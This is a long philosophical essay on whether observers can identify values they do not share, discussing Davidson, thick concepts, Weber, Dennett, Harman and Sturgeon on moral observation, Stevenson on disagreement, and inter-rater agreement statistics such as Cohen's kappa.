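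In one of Davidson's examples, a climber wants to see into the next valley. The easy mountain might give her the view, while the hard one certainly will. Suppose an easy climb with a view is worth 2 to her, the hard climb 1, and an easy climb without a view 0. If she thinks the chance of a view from the easy mountain is *p*, climbing it is worth 2*p*, so she will choose it when *p* is above one half. Anyone who knows her values can therefore learn something about her beliefs from her choice. Her choice can also reveal something about her values to someone who knows her beliefs. If she puts the chance at one in four and still takes the easy mountain, the hard climb must be worth less than 0.5 to her.

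Frank Ramsey showed, in an essay published in 1931, that a rich enough set of preferences reveals both how strongly a person believes things and how strongly she wants them. But his method requires knowing what her options are, and Davidson's interpreter doesn't yet know what the speaker's sentences describe. Davidson therefore assumes only that the interpreter can tell which of two sentences the speaker would rather have true, without understanding either one.

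He then uses a theory of Richard Jeffrey's, which scores a sentence by how welcome it would be to learn that it is true. A sentence that was bound to be true scores 0, because it isn't news. For any other sentence, the good news and the bad news must balance:

chance that it is true × score if true + chance that it is false × score if false = 0

Davidson imagines someone who would be equally glad to learn that tomorrow will pass without a nuclear war and that he will come across a quarter in the street. Suppose both sentences score 1. If he thinks the chance of avoiding a war is 0.999, news of a war must score −999. If he thinks the chance of finding a quarter is 0.01, the news that he won't find one scores only about −0.01. The interpreter can therefore work out how likely he thinks a sentence is to be true, without knowing what it means, by comparing how he feels about it and its negation.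 She has to identify his word for "not", but Davidson shows how a pattern in his preferences could reveal it.

At this point she knows how strongly he believes various sentences and wants them to be true, but not what they mean. To find out, she has to look at what affects him. If his confidence in a sentence rises whenever it rains near him, and rises more in a downpour than in a drizzle he can barely see, she will guess that it means "it is raining". In guessing this, she assumes that he notices rain roughly when she would and draws the same conclusion from it. Davidson thinks she has to treat desires in the same way. If the cold makes the speaker want some sentence to be true, her best starting guess is that the sentence describes something the cold would make her want.

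The principle of charity is the rule of interpreting people as largely consistent, right about the facts and drawn to what is good, by the interpreter's standards. Davidson thinks an interpreter must follow this rule out of necessity, not kindness, because if she could attribute any beliefs and desires to a speaker, she could fit almost any meanings to his sentences. He concludes that creatures with thoughts "necessarily share their leading values with us".

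### How much the interpreter has to share

Even if this argument works, it shows only that an interpreter must share *many* values with the people she interprets, not that she must share each value she detects. So it doesn't show that Clara must value chastity. She and the villagers agree about food, shelter, friendship and keeping children from harm. That may be enough for her to learn their language, and then they can tell her about chastity.

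Davidson says that an interpreter has to match the other person's values to her own only well enough to make sense of the differences that remain. He thinks we can usually understand someone who disagrees with us about a particular act more easily than someone who disagrees about a general principle.

It is also unclear whether the interpreter must have the shared values or only know what it is like to have them. A doctor who has lost all appetite can still see that a patient wants his lunch, because she remembers being hungry and knows what hungry people do. Davidson argues that we have to describe other people's desires in our own sentences, which get their meaning from the part they play in our own thoughts, feelings and behaviour. But hunger can play a large part in the doctor's thoughts even when she has no wish to eat. Her case suggests that an interpreter sometimes needs only to see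 the appeal of a thing, even one as basic as food.

### From shared values to objective ones

In a later essay, Davidson used the argument to defend the objectivity of values. He reasoned that if two people can disagree about value only when they share standards for settling the matter, there is an answer to who is right. Myers (2004), in *Finding Value in Davidson*, asked whether an argument against scepticism about values could follow the pattern of Davidson's argument against scepticism about the external world. In the external-world argument, a belief is about rain because rain typically causes it, so such beliefs can't be mostly false. Two people fix what they are talking about by responding to the rain and to each other, which Davidson called *triangulation*.

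*Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Paul Hurley* (Myers, 2020) argues that beliefs about value get their content in this way only if they answer to properties that are both normative and causal. Suppose two people see a man beating a donkey and both come to believe that there is reason to stop him. For the parallel with rain to hold, the fact that there is a reason to stop him must help to cause their belief. A sceptic would reply that the donkey's cries and the onlookers' upbringing explain the belief without it. In answer to a similar complaint, Davidson argued that colours also depend on more basic physical properties, but it is still objectively true that some things are green, and colours can explain things that physics can't.

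Myers supports his reading with an example. A woman wants to win at chess and believes the surest way is to play weak opponents. But she feels no inclination to play them, because she thinks winning is worthwhile only if it develops her skill. Myers concludes that her desire responds to her judgement about what winning is good for. According to Myers, Kirk Ludwig would explain the case by a further desire, to develop her skill, but Myers thinks the same question would arise about that desire. Hurley (2020), in *Davidson's Debt to Anscombe*, reads Davidson as going further and holding that evaluative judgements are part of what desires are.

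This dispute affects Clara more than the one about objectivity does. If Myers or Hurley is right, someone who recorded only that the woman wants to win would expect her to seek out weak opponents. To predict what she will do, we have to know what she values about winning.

In *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, Lillehammer grants the theory of interpretation and argues that it would require well-informed people who understand each other to agree only on comparatively basic values. The clearest examples are formal ones, such as being consistent, considering all the evidence and acting on one's own best judgement. We could say that communists, liberals and the Taliban all believe in justice, but we wouldn't learn from that how to resolve their conflicts.

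He gives several reasons why people who agree on the other facts might still disagree about value. The standards for applying a value term may involve values. For example, whether we ought to pay a man a compliment may depend on whether it would do him any good. People may also extend a term to new cases in more than one reasonable way, and they may dispute the standards, as they do with justice.

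Lillehammer seems right that the argument establishes little, though an interpreter probably has to share more values with the person she interprets than his formal examples suggest. When she sees a man run from a burning house, she has to assume that he would rather not burn, and she can't derive that from a rule of consistency. But she doesn't have to agree with him about taxes. If interpretation requires fewer shared values, an interpreter can detect more values that she doesn't hold.

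### Feelings as a check on the interpreter

Davidson thought his argument also explains how we can compare the strength of different people's desires. Someone selling a house may judge that one buyer wants it more than another does. On his view, she already has a basis for this comparison because she identified both buyers' desires by fitting them to her own, so she doesn't have to choose a scale.

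J. R. G. Williams, in *Affect, desire and interpretation*, shows how this sort of interpretation could go wrong. Bob hates running, but he hates nearly everything else more. His counterpart, Bob*, loves running and loves nearly everything else a little less. Running might be worth −2 to Bob and television −5, while for Bob* they are worth 8 and 5. Adding 10 to all of Bob's values doesn't change their order, so the two men always make the same choices. They have also led similar lives. An interpreter who gave each man the desires that seem most reasonable in his circumstances would therefore give both the same ones and miss that Bob is miserable.

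J. R. G. Williams therefore adds feelings of pleasure and displeasure to the facts that an interpretation must fit. He links these feelings to desire by a norm that believing something should feel pleasant or unpleasant to a given degree only if the person desires that thing, or is averse to it, to the same degree. Bob dislikes nearly everything that happens to him, so the interpretation that makes him most rational includes strong aversions.

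The norm concerns what people want for its own sake. In one example, a commander rejoices at seeing a red flag over a castle because it means his troops have won, not because he cares about flags. The norm also doesn't require people to want whatever pleases them. J. R. G. Williams thinks that someone who enjoys other people's suffering should change how he feels rather than start wanting them to suffer.

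This would make the interpretation depend less on the interpreter's own likes and dislikes, since the evidence now includes how things feel to Bob. But it also requires new assumptions. J. R. G. Williams assumes that everyone's feelings lie on the same scale, so that Bob's displeasure can match someone else's in strength. He also discusses Sally, who campaigns against climate change but gets far angrier when someone jumps a queue. He treats her as partly irrational because her feelings are out of proportion to her desires. An observer who agrees is making a normative assumption by trusting Sally's campaigning over her anger.

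Feelings are also weak evidence of exactly what a person cares about. If a villager is upset that his neighbour has been writing love letters to a married woman, Clara can't tell from his distress whether he objects to the unchastity, the deceit or the gossip.

### Which people count as chaste

Thick concepts describe and evaluate at once. John McDowell, in a 1981 paper, and Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), doubted that an outsider could learn where such a concept applies if she treated it simply as a label for certain kinds of behaviour.

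Suppose Clara tries to find a rule that fits how the villagers use the word "chaste", without asking what they admire about chastity. After a few weeks, she decides that a chaste person is one who has no sex outside marriage.

| Person | Under Clara's rule | According to the villagers |
|---|---|---|
| A wife who sleeps with her husband | Chaste | Chaste |
| A husband who touches nobody else but writes love letters to a neighbour | Chaste | Unchaste |
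| A bachelor who would sleep with anyone, but whom everyone refuses | Chaste | Unchaste |
| An unmarried woman whom a soldier has raped | Unchaste | Chaste |

Some communities have treated the woman in the last row as dishonoured. But after the sack of Rome in 410, Augustine argued for the same verdict as the villagers, because chastity belongs to the mind and nobody can take it by force.

Clara can repair her rule by adding love letters, counting only what people do willingly, and making an exception for bachelors with no opportunities. Then a married sculptor spends a month carving a nude from a live model. Her rule doesn't cover sculptors, and she could extend it to call them either chaste or unchaste. A villager knows to ask whether he keeps finding reasons for another sitting, because she admires people who keep their desires within their marriages and wants to know whether the sculptor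 is doing so.

McDowell argues that the cases may share nothing that we could describe without mentioning what people admire in them. If so, Clara could not work out new verdicts from a list of past ones. She would at least have to try to make sense of the villagers' admiration. Bernard Williams similarly thought that an observer has to grasp the point of such a concept imaginatively.

Neither McDowell nor Bernard Williams thought that the observer must share the value. McDowell remarked that an observer need have no difficulty predicting how people will use the word without sharing their admiration. Williams described a sympathetic observer who can report how the villagers use their concept, anticipate what they will say, and join in their discussions, though the concept is not really hers. The argument from thick concepts is therefore only an argument that Clara must see the appeal of chastity.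 People who cite it to show that only insiders can recognise a community's values are claiming more than McDowell and Williams did.

### Blackburn and Väyrynen

Simon Blackburn replied to McDowell in 1981 that a group of people may react in the same way to things that have nothing else in common. Jokes, for instance, may share no feature except that people find them funny. A thick concept could similarly combine an attitude with whatever mix of things prompts it. So the lack of a pattern in those things is no evidence that people who have the concept perceive a special property that others miss.

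This reply is about what values are, and it does little to help Clara. If funny remarks have nothing in common except that they amuse people, someone with no sense of humour could memorise a thousand of them and still be unable to tell whether the next one will get a laugh. She would do better if she could imagine being amused. An observer therefore needs more than a list of examples on either account. On Blackburn's, she may need to simulate a reaction, while McDowell thinks she must grasp a point.

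Pekka Väyrynen has questioned whether the lack of a pattern has anything to do with evaluation. Many ordinary words are also hard to define in simpler terms, because what they apply to depends on context. No single height in centimetres marks where "tall" begins, since a tall toddler is shorter than a short adult. Clara's rule may have failed for the same reason.

In *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), Väyrynen also argues that the meaning of thick words is only descriptive, even though people who use them usually convey approval or disapproval. He considers people who reject the values associated with a word. Someone who sees nothing wrong with open displays of sexuality, for example, is reluctant to call a cabaret lewd, but also reluctant to say that it is *not* lewd. If "lewd" meant "sexual in a way that is bad", she could say without reluctance that the cabaret is not lewd.

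If Väyrynen is right, Clara can call the sculptor unchaste and speak truly, though she would have to make clear that she isn't criticising him. But she still has to learn how context affects the word. To apply "tall", she needs to know whether people are discussing toddlers or basketball players. To apply "chaste", she may need to know what worries the villagers, and it is hard to see how she could learn that without coming to understand why they care.

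Researchers could test whether she needs this understanding. They could give two groups of outsiders the same fifty verdicts from the village, explain to only one group what the villagers admire, and ask both to predict fifty new verdicts. If the groups did equally well, examples would be enough. A language model that applied the word correctly after training on examples would be weaker evidence, because it might also have learned the explanation from its training text.

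### Weber on understanding without agreeing

The sociologist Max Weber spent much of his career explaining the conduct of people whose values he did not hold, among them Puritans and Confucian officials. He repeated a saying that one need not have been Caesar to understand Caesar. In 1917 he discussed a jurist who would not have an anarchist teach law, because anarchists deny that any law is valid. Weber disagreed. He thought an anarchist could be a good legal scholar, and might notice problems in the foundations of law that other scholars overlook because they take those foundations for granted.

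If Weber is right about the anarchist, an observer doesn't have to share a value to detect it, and may sometimes detect it better because she doesn't share it. Likewise, Clara can become an expert on who is chaste while still thinking chastity doesn't matter. She still needs to have a good deal in common with the villagers to understand them at all, which is Davidson's general point.

Weber was more cautious about whether an observer must be able to see a value's appeal. In *Economy and Society*, he wrote that the further other people's ultimate values are from our own, the harder it is to understand them by empathy, and that sometimes we can grasp them only intellectually. If even that fails, we may have to accept them as given and explain people's conduct as well as we can on that basis. One of his examples was acts of religious devotion, which puzzle people who have no such feelings themselves.

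Weber's last resort is still a way of detecting a value. If Clara never saw the appeal of chastity, she could still notice that the villagers praise some people, shun others and break off engagements over it, and she could repeat the verdicts she had heard. But she would often be wrong about new cases like the sculptor's, and she might not know which of her predictions to trust. An observer can therefore discover that people hold a value without seeing its appeal, but she probably needs to see its appeal to know which cases it covers.

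She also needs the concept to report the value correctly. Without it, she might write that the villagers are afraid of unwanted pregnancies. But she doesn't need to have the concept when she arrives. She could notice that people admire the faithful wife and disapprove of the letter-writer, realise she has no word for the difference, and ask someone to explain.

Understanding can also mislead. An observer who easily sympathises with a value may attribute her own reasons to the people she studies. Weber insisted that even an interpretation that feels convincing remains a hypothesis until someone has checked it against what people do.

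### Whether "observer-dependent" means "arbitrary"

Davidson and the American philosopher Daniel Dennett tie facts about what people want even more closely to an observer. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne attributes to both the idea that there is no gap between our best judgements of a person's beliefs and desires and the truth about them. On this view, if an ideal interpreter with all the relevant evidence would say that a man wants to be left alone, then that is what he wants.

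Byrne explains why the ideal interpreter couldn't make someone want something just by saying that he wants it. Similarly, someone might hold that a state of affairs is good exactly when an ideally impartial observer would judge it good, so that anyone who disagreed with the observer would be mistaken. Like the observer, the interpreter isn't free to say what she likes, since she would not interpret two people differently unless they or their surroundings differed physically. Davidson adds that we could call her interpretation a distortion only if we had some other idea of what desires are really like, and he thinks we have none.

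It is harder to know what to say if two ideal interpreters disagree. The Mormons and the people in the park gave different answers about Susan, and more evidence might show that one group was wrong. If it didn't, we might have to say there is no definite answer. Byrne notes that Dennett and Davidson both accept this for some beliefs and desires. But even if a few cases have no definite answer, that doesn't make all answers equally good.

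Dennett's own example is a chess computer. Predicting its next move from its physical make-up or its design would take far too long. It is much easier to treat the computer as an opponent with beliefs and desires, which Dennett calls taking the *intentional stance*. In a passage that Byrne quotes, Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way really does have beliefs, and that having beliefs involves nothing more.

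Daniel Dennett imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he ordered some shares. They would still not see that the stockbroker could have ordered the same shares with quite different movements, by telephoning instead of typing, with the same effect on the market. People who know that he wants the shares can see this. The pattern these different movements share is there whether or not anyone notices it, but only someone who takes the intentional stance, which explains behavior by beliefs and desires, will see it.

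"Real Patterns" (Dennett, 1991) argues that such a pattern is real, roughly, if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. We could describe a badly printed chessboard by listing the colours of all 64 squares, or we could say that the colours alternate except on three squares. The shorter description works because of how the board is, not how we feel about it. In the same way, "she values her privacy, though she leaves the curtains open in summer" summarises many things a woman does. The same description would fail for her exhibitionist brother, because his behaviour would contradict it more often than fit it.

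Dennett accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own exceptions, and that there might be no further fact that decides between them. His test also can't distinguish the cake-lover from the cake-hater, because their descriptions are about equally short. To exclude the cake-hater, he needs something like the principle of charity, and he does tell the observer to begin by assuming that a creature has the desires it ought to have, such as for food, comfort and the absence of pain.

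What an observer finds depends partly on what she assumes people generally want, and an observer who wanted very different things might assume something else. But once she has made these assumptions, the people she observes can prove her wrong. If Clara decides that the villagers admire obedience to the priest rather than control over desire, she will expect them to approve of the sculptor once the priest permits him to carve, and she can see whether they do.

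## Agreement on physical facts and disagreement about value

Suppose Clara and her brother argue about whether the villagers are *right* to admire chastity. They may agree about everything anyone in the village has done, said and felt, and still disagree. They could settle a disagreement about the height of the church tower by measuring it, but it is hard to think what they could measure to settle this one.

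### The proton and the cat

In *Ethics and observation*, Harman (1977) grants that we do test moral principles in a way, by comparing them with our feelings about imagined situations. For example, the principle that we should always prefer one death to five seems right when a doctor can save either one badly injured patient or five others, but wrong when a surgeon could save five patients by cutting up a healthy man for his organs. Harman asks whether we can also test moral principles against the world, as scientists test theirs.

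Suppose you turn a corner and see children pour petrol over a cat and set it alight. You see at once that this is wrong. Harman compares you with a physicist who sees a trail in a cloud chamber, a device in which charged particles leave visible tracks, and thinks "there goes a proton". Both judgements are immediate and depend on what the observer has learned. According to Harman, they differ in what we must assume to explain why the observer made them.

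We can reasonably explain the physicist's thought by assuming that a proton passed through the chamber and left the trail she saw. To explain your thought that burning the cat is wrong, we need to assume that the children really were burning it and that you have a moral outlook that condemns this. Assuming that it really is wrong seems to add nothing to the explanation. So your thought seems to be evidence only about you, whereas the physicist's is evidence of a proton.

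Harman considers the objection that the children may have burned the cat *because* it was wrong, so that the wrongness of the act would help explain what you saw. He answers that their belief that it was wrong would explain the burning just as well. He also considers whether ethics might be like mathematics, since numbers can't be seen either. But physicists use mathematics to explain what they observe, so observation supports mathematics indirectly, and they never seem to need a moral principle in their explanations.

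Harman does not immediately conclude that there are no moral facts. He points out that we can have evidence for claims about the average American, even though such claims never explain what we observe about any particular American.

### Sturgeon's reply

Nicholas Sturgeon thinks moral facts explain a great deal. Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022) lists some of his examples. In one, Hitler's moral depravity helps explain what he did. In another, North American slavery was much worse than earlier forms in Latin America, which helps explain why widespread opposition to slavery arose when and where it did.

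Sturgeon also proposes a test, which MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) quotes. If an assumption is completely irrelevant to explaining some fact, then the fact would have been the same even if the assumption had been false. Sturgeon thinks you would not have condemned the children if they had done nothing wrong. Their act was wrong because it was pointlessly cruel. To do nothing wrong, they would have had to do something else, such as stroke the cat, and you would not have condemned that.

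This argument assumes that pointless cruelty is wrong, which a moral sceptic will not grant. Field (2010) reports Sturgeon's answer that the physicist relies on a theory too. If her theory were false and such trails appeared without protons, she would think "there goes a proton" whether or not one had passed. Chemists once took certain phenomena as signs of phlogiston, which does not exist. If we may assume that the physicist's theory is roughly right, Sturgeon sees no reason we cannot assume the same of our moral outlook.

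In 1986 Harman replied that passing the test is not enough. He wanted an account of *how* an act's wrongness could affect what people think of the act. We can't believe, for example, that the wrongness changes the light that reaches their eyes.

Sturgeon's test may be too easy to pass. Suppose a ticket machine recognises a genuine €50 note by its magnetic ink. If the note had not been genuine, it would probably have lacked the ink, and the machine would have rejected it. By Sturgeon's test, then, the machine accepted the note because it was genuine. But the machine responds only to the ink, and it would also accept a forgery with the right ink.

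We can't make a similar forgery of a wrong act. Most philosophers accept *supervenience*, the principle that two possible worlds with the same natural facts can't differ in their moral facts (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Naturalism*). If they are right, nobody could produce an act exactly like burning the cat except that it wasn't wrong, and see whether you still condemned it.

Sturgeon replies that Harman's objection would also rule out explanations most people accept. Pain depends on what happens in the nervous system much as wrongness depends on an act's other features, yet few people conclude that nerve cells alone make us wince and that pain never does. He thinks we need a special reason to treat wrongness differently. According to Field, Alexander Miller answers that Sturgeon offered his test as sufficient to show that wrongness explains our reactions, but that passing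 the test is not enough to show this.

Sturgeon's reply does show that people who already trust their moral outlook can consistently use moral facts in their explanations. It is less useful to people whose outlooks differ, because each of them can apply Sturgeon's test and get the answer they already had. If Clara condemns a bullfight and her brother enjoys it, each can claim to be responding to what the bullfight is really like and attribute the other's reaction to upbringing.

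### Quine and the missing checkpoints

The American philosopher W. V. Quine called ethics "methodologically infirm" compared with science. According to *Quine on Ethics* (1998), he thought so because science, unlike ethics, responds to observation. We can check a prediction about an eclipse by watching the sky, and whether the eclipse happens doesn't depend on our theory. But Quine thought that we can judge an act only by our own moral standards.

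In *Quine, Davidson, and the Naturalization of Metaethics*, Feleppa writes that Quine thought ethics lacks *observation sentences*, such as "It's raining". Anyone who knows the language and is standing in the street will agree or disagree with that sentence at once, whatever else they believe. Scientists who disagree about a theory can check it against sentences like this.

When people see children burning a cat in the street, "That's wrong" comes fairly close to being an observation sentence, since nearly every witness would agree with it. But many of them would change their minds if they learned something they couldn't see, such as that the cat had died of a dangerous infection and a vet had told the children to burn the body. Agreement also disappears in the cases where we most need a way to check our judgments. For example, spectators at a bullfight see the same event but disagree about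 whether it is wrong.

Moral codes have observable consequences too. If parents think they ought to beat their children because it will make the children kind, we can find out whether it does. The answer can change people's minds, but only if they already value kindness.

### What physicists can do when they disagree

Seeing a proton also takes training and theory. An untrained visitor to the laboratory would see only a white streak in the cloud chamber. Harman accepts this and says that even seeing a cat on fire requires some idea of what cats and fire are.

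Trained physicists can even see things that aren't there. In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist in Nancy, announced that he had discovered a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. Observers looked for the rays by watching whether a faint light became slightly brighter. Dozens of other scientists soon reported seeing the effect. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory. In the dark, he secretly removed the prism that was supposed to bend the rays, and the experimenters kept reporting them in the same places.

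Harman would have to explain these reports by the observers' psychology, as he explains your reaction to the cat. Physicists, too, can see what they have learned to see, so this can't be what distinguishes the cat from the proton. But in 1904 physicists had a way to find out whether observers were seeing something that was there. Wood's trick worked because both sides expected the rays to move or vanish when the prism was removed, and people could accept the result whether or not they believed in N-rays.

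We could try a version of this trick on a moral observer by replacing the cat with a lifelike dummy. If the observer still cried out, we would know that they had responded to apparent suffering. But Clara and her brother already agree that the bull suffers. To test whether its suffering makes the bullfight wrong, we would have to remove the wrongness but keep the suffering, and they would disagree about whether we had succeeded.

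Physicists also have instruments that work the same way for people who disagree. Someone who doubts that a proton left a trail can put the chamber in a magnetic field and measure how sharply the trail bends, since a lighter particle at the same speed would bend more. If she and her opponents agree on where the trail runs and accept the rules for working out a particle's mass and charge from it, they can settle what left it. Clara and her brother can similarly agree that the bull bled for twenty minutes, but they have no shared rule for getting from that fact to a verdict.

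Disagreements about physical facts and about value differ in degree, because scientists also rely on judgements that instruments cannot make. Alexandrova, in *Value-Added Science*, notes that facts alone do not determine which theory to accept, and that scientists often choose by judging which is simplest or most elegant. Physicists have argued for a century about how to interpret quantum mechanics while largely agreeing on what their instruments will read. Some moral disputes do end. Hardly anyone now defends slavery, for example, though Harman and Sturgeon could still disagree about whether people discovered that it was wrong or came to feel differently about it.

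### Disagreement in belief and in attitude

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished two kinds of disagreement in "The Nature of Ethical Disagreement" (1948). Two people disagree *in belief* when they hold incompatible views of the facts, and *in attitude* when one favours something the other opposes.

Suppose Anna mends her clothes, never eats out and saves a third of her salary. Her neighbour Vera says thrift is good, and another neighbour, Oskar, says it isn't. They may disagree partly in belief. Vera may think savings usually protect a family from ruin, while Oskar thinks inflation destroys their value, and they could check the figures. But Oskar might accept Vera's figures and still dislike the idea of spending one's life preparing for misfortune. They would then disagree only in attitude, and more figures might not resolve the disagreement. Vera could still try to change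 how he feels, for example by introducing him to an aunt who lost her house.

People can also agree about value while disagreeing about facts. Oskar might start to favour thrift because he thinks it is good for the climate, which Vera doubts. Stevenson observed that moral arguments usually end once people's attitudes agree, even if some of their beliefs still differ.

It is hard to find out how often people who disagree about value agree on all the relevant facts. Philosophers who believe in objective moral facts usually suggest other explanations for moral disagreement, such as factual mistakes, bias and lack of imagination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* calls these "defusing explanations", because they would show that a disagreement was not fundamentally about morality.

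Richard Brandt studied the ethics of the Hopi in the 1940s. Hopi children caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long, and the adults did not object. Brandt looked for a belief that would explain this, such as that birds feel no pain or are rewarded after death. He found none and concluded that the Hopi had a different attitude towards animals. This is one of the best examples of a disagreement in attitude, but it is hard to prove that a belief is absent. People may not mention what seems obvious to them, and an outsider may not know what to ask.

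In 2019, Oliver Curry and colleagues studied how societies judge behaviour that solves common problems of cooperation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, societies from small bands of hunter-gatherers to industrial democracies always regarded such behaviour as good or at least neutral. This suggests that philosophers may have exaggerated how much people disagree about morality. However, two societies can both admire loyalty to relatives and fairness to strangers and still disagree about whether an official should give his nephew a job.

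### Measuring agreement between raters

Researchers in many fields ask several people to label the same items, such as X-rays or online comments. For example, two people might each read 100 comments and decide whether each one is offensive. Researchers call the extent to which the labels match *inter-rater agreement*.

| | Second rater: offensive | Second rater: not offensive |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: offensive | 40 | 10 |
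| First rater: not offensive | 10 | 40 |

They agree on 80 comments out of 100. But each of them called half of the comments offensive, so if they had labelled the comments by tossing coins, they would have agreed on about 50. *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

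Kappa here is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6, which means the raters achieved 60 per cent of the agreement possible beyond chance. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as we would expect by chance.

The correction matters most when one label is rare. Suppose each rater calls only 10 of 100 comments offensive, and they agree on two of these. They also agree that 82 comments are not offensive, so their raw agreement is 84 per cent, which is higher than before. But two people who each picked 10 comments at random would agree on about 82 per cent (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa is therefore 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11.

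Jiaxin Pei and David Jurgens (2023) collected labels on factual and evaluative questions for a dataset called POPQUORN. It contains 45,000 labels from 1,484 people, chosen to match the American population in sex, age and race. In one task, people searched a passage for the answer to a question. In another, they rated how offensive online comments were. Black participants tended to rate the same comments as more offensive than other groups did, and people over 60 rated them as more offensive than middle-aged people did. Men and women did not differ significantly.

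People's answers on the reading task also varied with their race and age, and to a smaller extent with their education, even though the passage contained the right answer and it was the same for every reader. So a difference between groups of raters does not by itself show that a question is a matter of opinion.

Aida Davani and colleagues (2024) asked more than 4,000 people in 21 countries to rate the offensiveness of about 4,500 English sentences and to fill in a questionnaire about their moral values. The ratings differed considerably between regions, and the raters' moral values helped explain the differences. A researcher who uses such ratings to find out whether a sentence is offensive may therefore be partly measuring what the raters value, which matters to anyone who pools the ratings to train a model.

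### What agreement can and can't show

There can be a fact to find even when people often disagree about it. In 2015 Joann Elmore and colleagues compared the diagnoses of 115 American pathologists with those of an expert panel, using slides from 240 breast biopsies. The pathologists agreed with the panel on 96 per cent of their readings of invasive cancer, but only 48 per cent of readings of atypia, a condition in which cells look abnormal without being cancerous. The boundary of atypia may be partly a matter of convention, but the shape of the cells and whether the woman they came from develops cancer are physical facts.

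High agreement does not show that there is a fact either. When psychologists show people a rounded shape and a spiky one and ask which is "bouba" and which is "kiki", around 95 per cent in some studies call the rounded one "bouba". Nobody thinks "bouba" is the shape's real name. People agree because they associate sounds with shapes in similar ways. Nearly everyone condemns burning a cat, and Harman could similarly explain this agreement by people's shared feelings.

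Researchers could learn more about a disagreement by giving raters more information and seeing whether they then agree. If pathologists agree after seeing more slides from the same patient, they probably disagreed earlier about what was in the tissue. Raters who disagree about an insulting comment could read the whole conversation to find out whether the writer was joking with a friend. Any disagreement that disappears was probably in belief. If the raters agree about what the writer meant, whom he hurt and how badly, but still disagree about whether the comment is acceptable, we have better reason to think they disagree in attitude.

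Even then, we would not know whether one of the raters was mistaken, because the labels would be the same under either of two explanations. Sturgeon could say that one rater sees the wrong in the comment and the other does not, while Stevenson would say that they feel differently about it.

### Whether people treat moral claims as objective

Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley began a line of research in 2008 on how ordinary people regard moral claims. They gave participants factual, moral and other statements, and asked whether each one was true or just an opinion. They also asked participants whether, if someone disagreed with them, at least one of the two had to be mistaken. Philosophers call it *faultless disagreement* when neither person has to be mistaken. Many people would accept that a disagreement about whether pistachio ice cream is delicious can be faultless, but not one about whether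 the Earth goes around the Sun.

On average, participants treated moral claims as less objective than plain factual claims but more objective than claims about taste or etiquette. They treated some moral claims as matters of fact and others as matters of opinion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several later studies found the same pattern, even when participants decided which issues were moral.

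Part of the explanation may be that people look at how many others agree with them. In later work, Goodwin and Darley found that people treated a moral belief as more objective when they thought it was widely shared. If people infer objectivity from agreement, the shapes called "bouba" and "kiki" should make us doubt that inference.

The answers also depend on who disagrees. Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues (2011) described a man who tests a new knife by stabbing a passer-by. When participants imagined that one fellow student approved of this and another condemned it, they tended to say that at least one must be wrong. They were less sure when one of the two came from a very different culture, and less sure still when one was an alien who cared only about increasing the number of pentagons in the universe.

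People who seem to believe in objective morality may have imagined only disagreements among people like themselves. But participants may also have doubted that an alien who cares only about pentagons means the same thing by "wrong" as they do. If he means something different, he and the student are not really disagreeing, and neither has to be mistaken.

Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Wright (2020) designed new questions to avoid some of the confusions in the earlier studies. Most of their participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought that the truth of a moral claim depends on a person's own beliefs or on the prevailing beliefs in that person's culture.

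These findings weaken one argument for moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what people think. Some realists have claimed that their view fits ordinary moral thinking, and that the burden of proof therefore falls on their opponents. If most people are not realists, or are realists only about some issues, the view loses that advantage. But the findings do not show that realism is false, just as a survey of beliefs about protons would not show whether protons exist.

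### Whether Anna values thrift

Vera and Oskar disagree about whether thrift is good, but they can agree that Anna values it. They have seen her darn her socks and fret after buying a coat, and have heard her call waste shameful. They can also see whether she stays thrifty if she wins some money and no longer needs to save.

Their disagreement about thrift may lead them to disagree about Anna too if they use evaluative words to describe her. "Thrift" sounds like praise to many people, so Oskar may prefer to say that Anna is stingy and values money rather than thrift. If they both think she saves because she hates waste, they can avoid the dispute by saying that.

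A researcher may also build a value judgement into the definition of what she is measuring. Alexandrova uses the term *mixed claim* for an empirical claim that relies on at least one such definition. Her examples come from research on well-being and include the claim that long commutes lower it. If a researcher defines thrift as saving *sensibly*, she has to decide whether Anna's saving is sensible before she can report that Anna values thrift, and Vera and Oskar will answer differently.

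The philosopher Ernest Nagel recommended separating the two parts of such a claim. The researcher could report that *if* thrift means avoiding waste and spending less than one earns, then Anna values it. Both neighbours could accept this. Alexandrova thinks this separation is often impractical because researchers also make value judgements when they decide, for instance, which of a person's answers reflect serious thought.

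Alexandrova proposes that researchers state their value judgements openly and check whether people with different values would dispute the result. Unemployment seems to harm every aspect of a person's life, so researchers can say that it lowers well-being without settling exactly what well-being is. Higher earnings are harder to assess because they are associated with greater life satisfaction but not with happier feelings. When a result depends on how well-being is defined, Alexandrova wants experts and the people affected to debate the measure.

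Suppose Anna spends two months' savings every spring on a week at a grand hotel by the sea. Vera, who admires thrift, calls this a lapse. Oskar thinks it is the only week of the year when Anna does what she really wants. They disagree about what Anna values, and each has used their own opinion of thrift to decide which part of her behaviour is the mistake.

A researcher could follow Alexandrova's advice and check whether the hotel stay changes the conclusion. If Anna still appears to value thrift when the holiday counts fully against it, Vera and Oskar don't have to agree about the holiday. If the conclusion does depend on it, they need to know more about how Anna regards those weeks. If she comes home ashamed and spends very little until June, that supports Vera. But if she treasures the hotel bill as a keepsake, Vera will have to reconsider.

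## Systems that learn preferences from clicks and ratings

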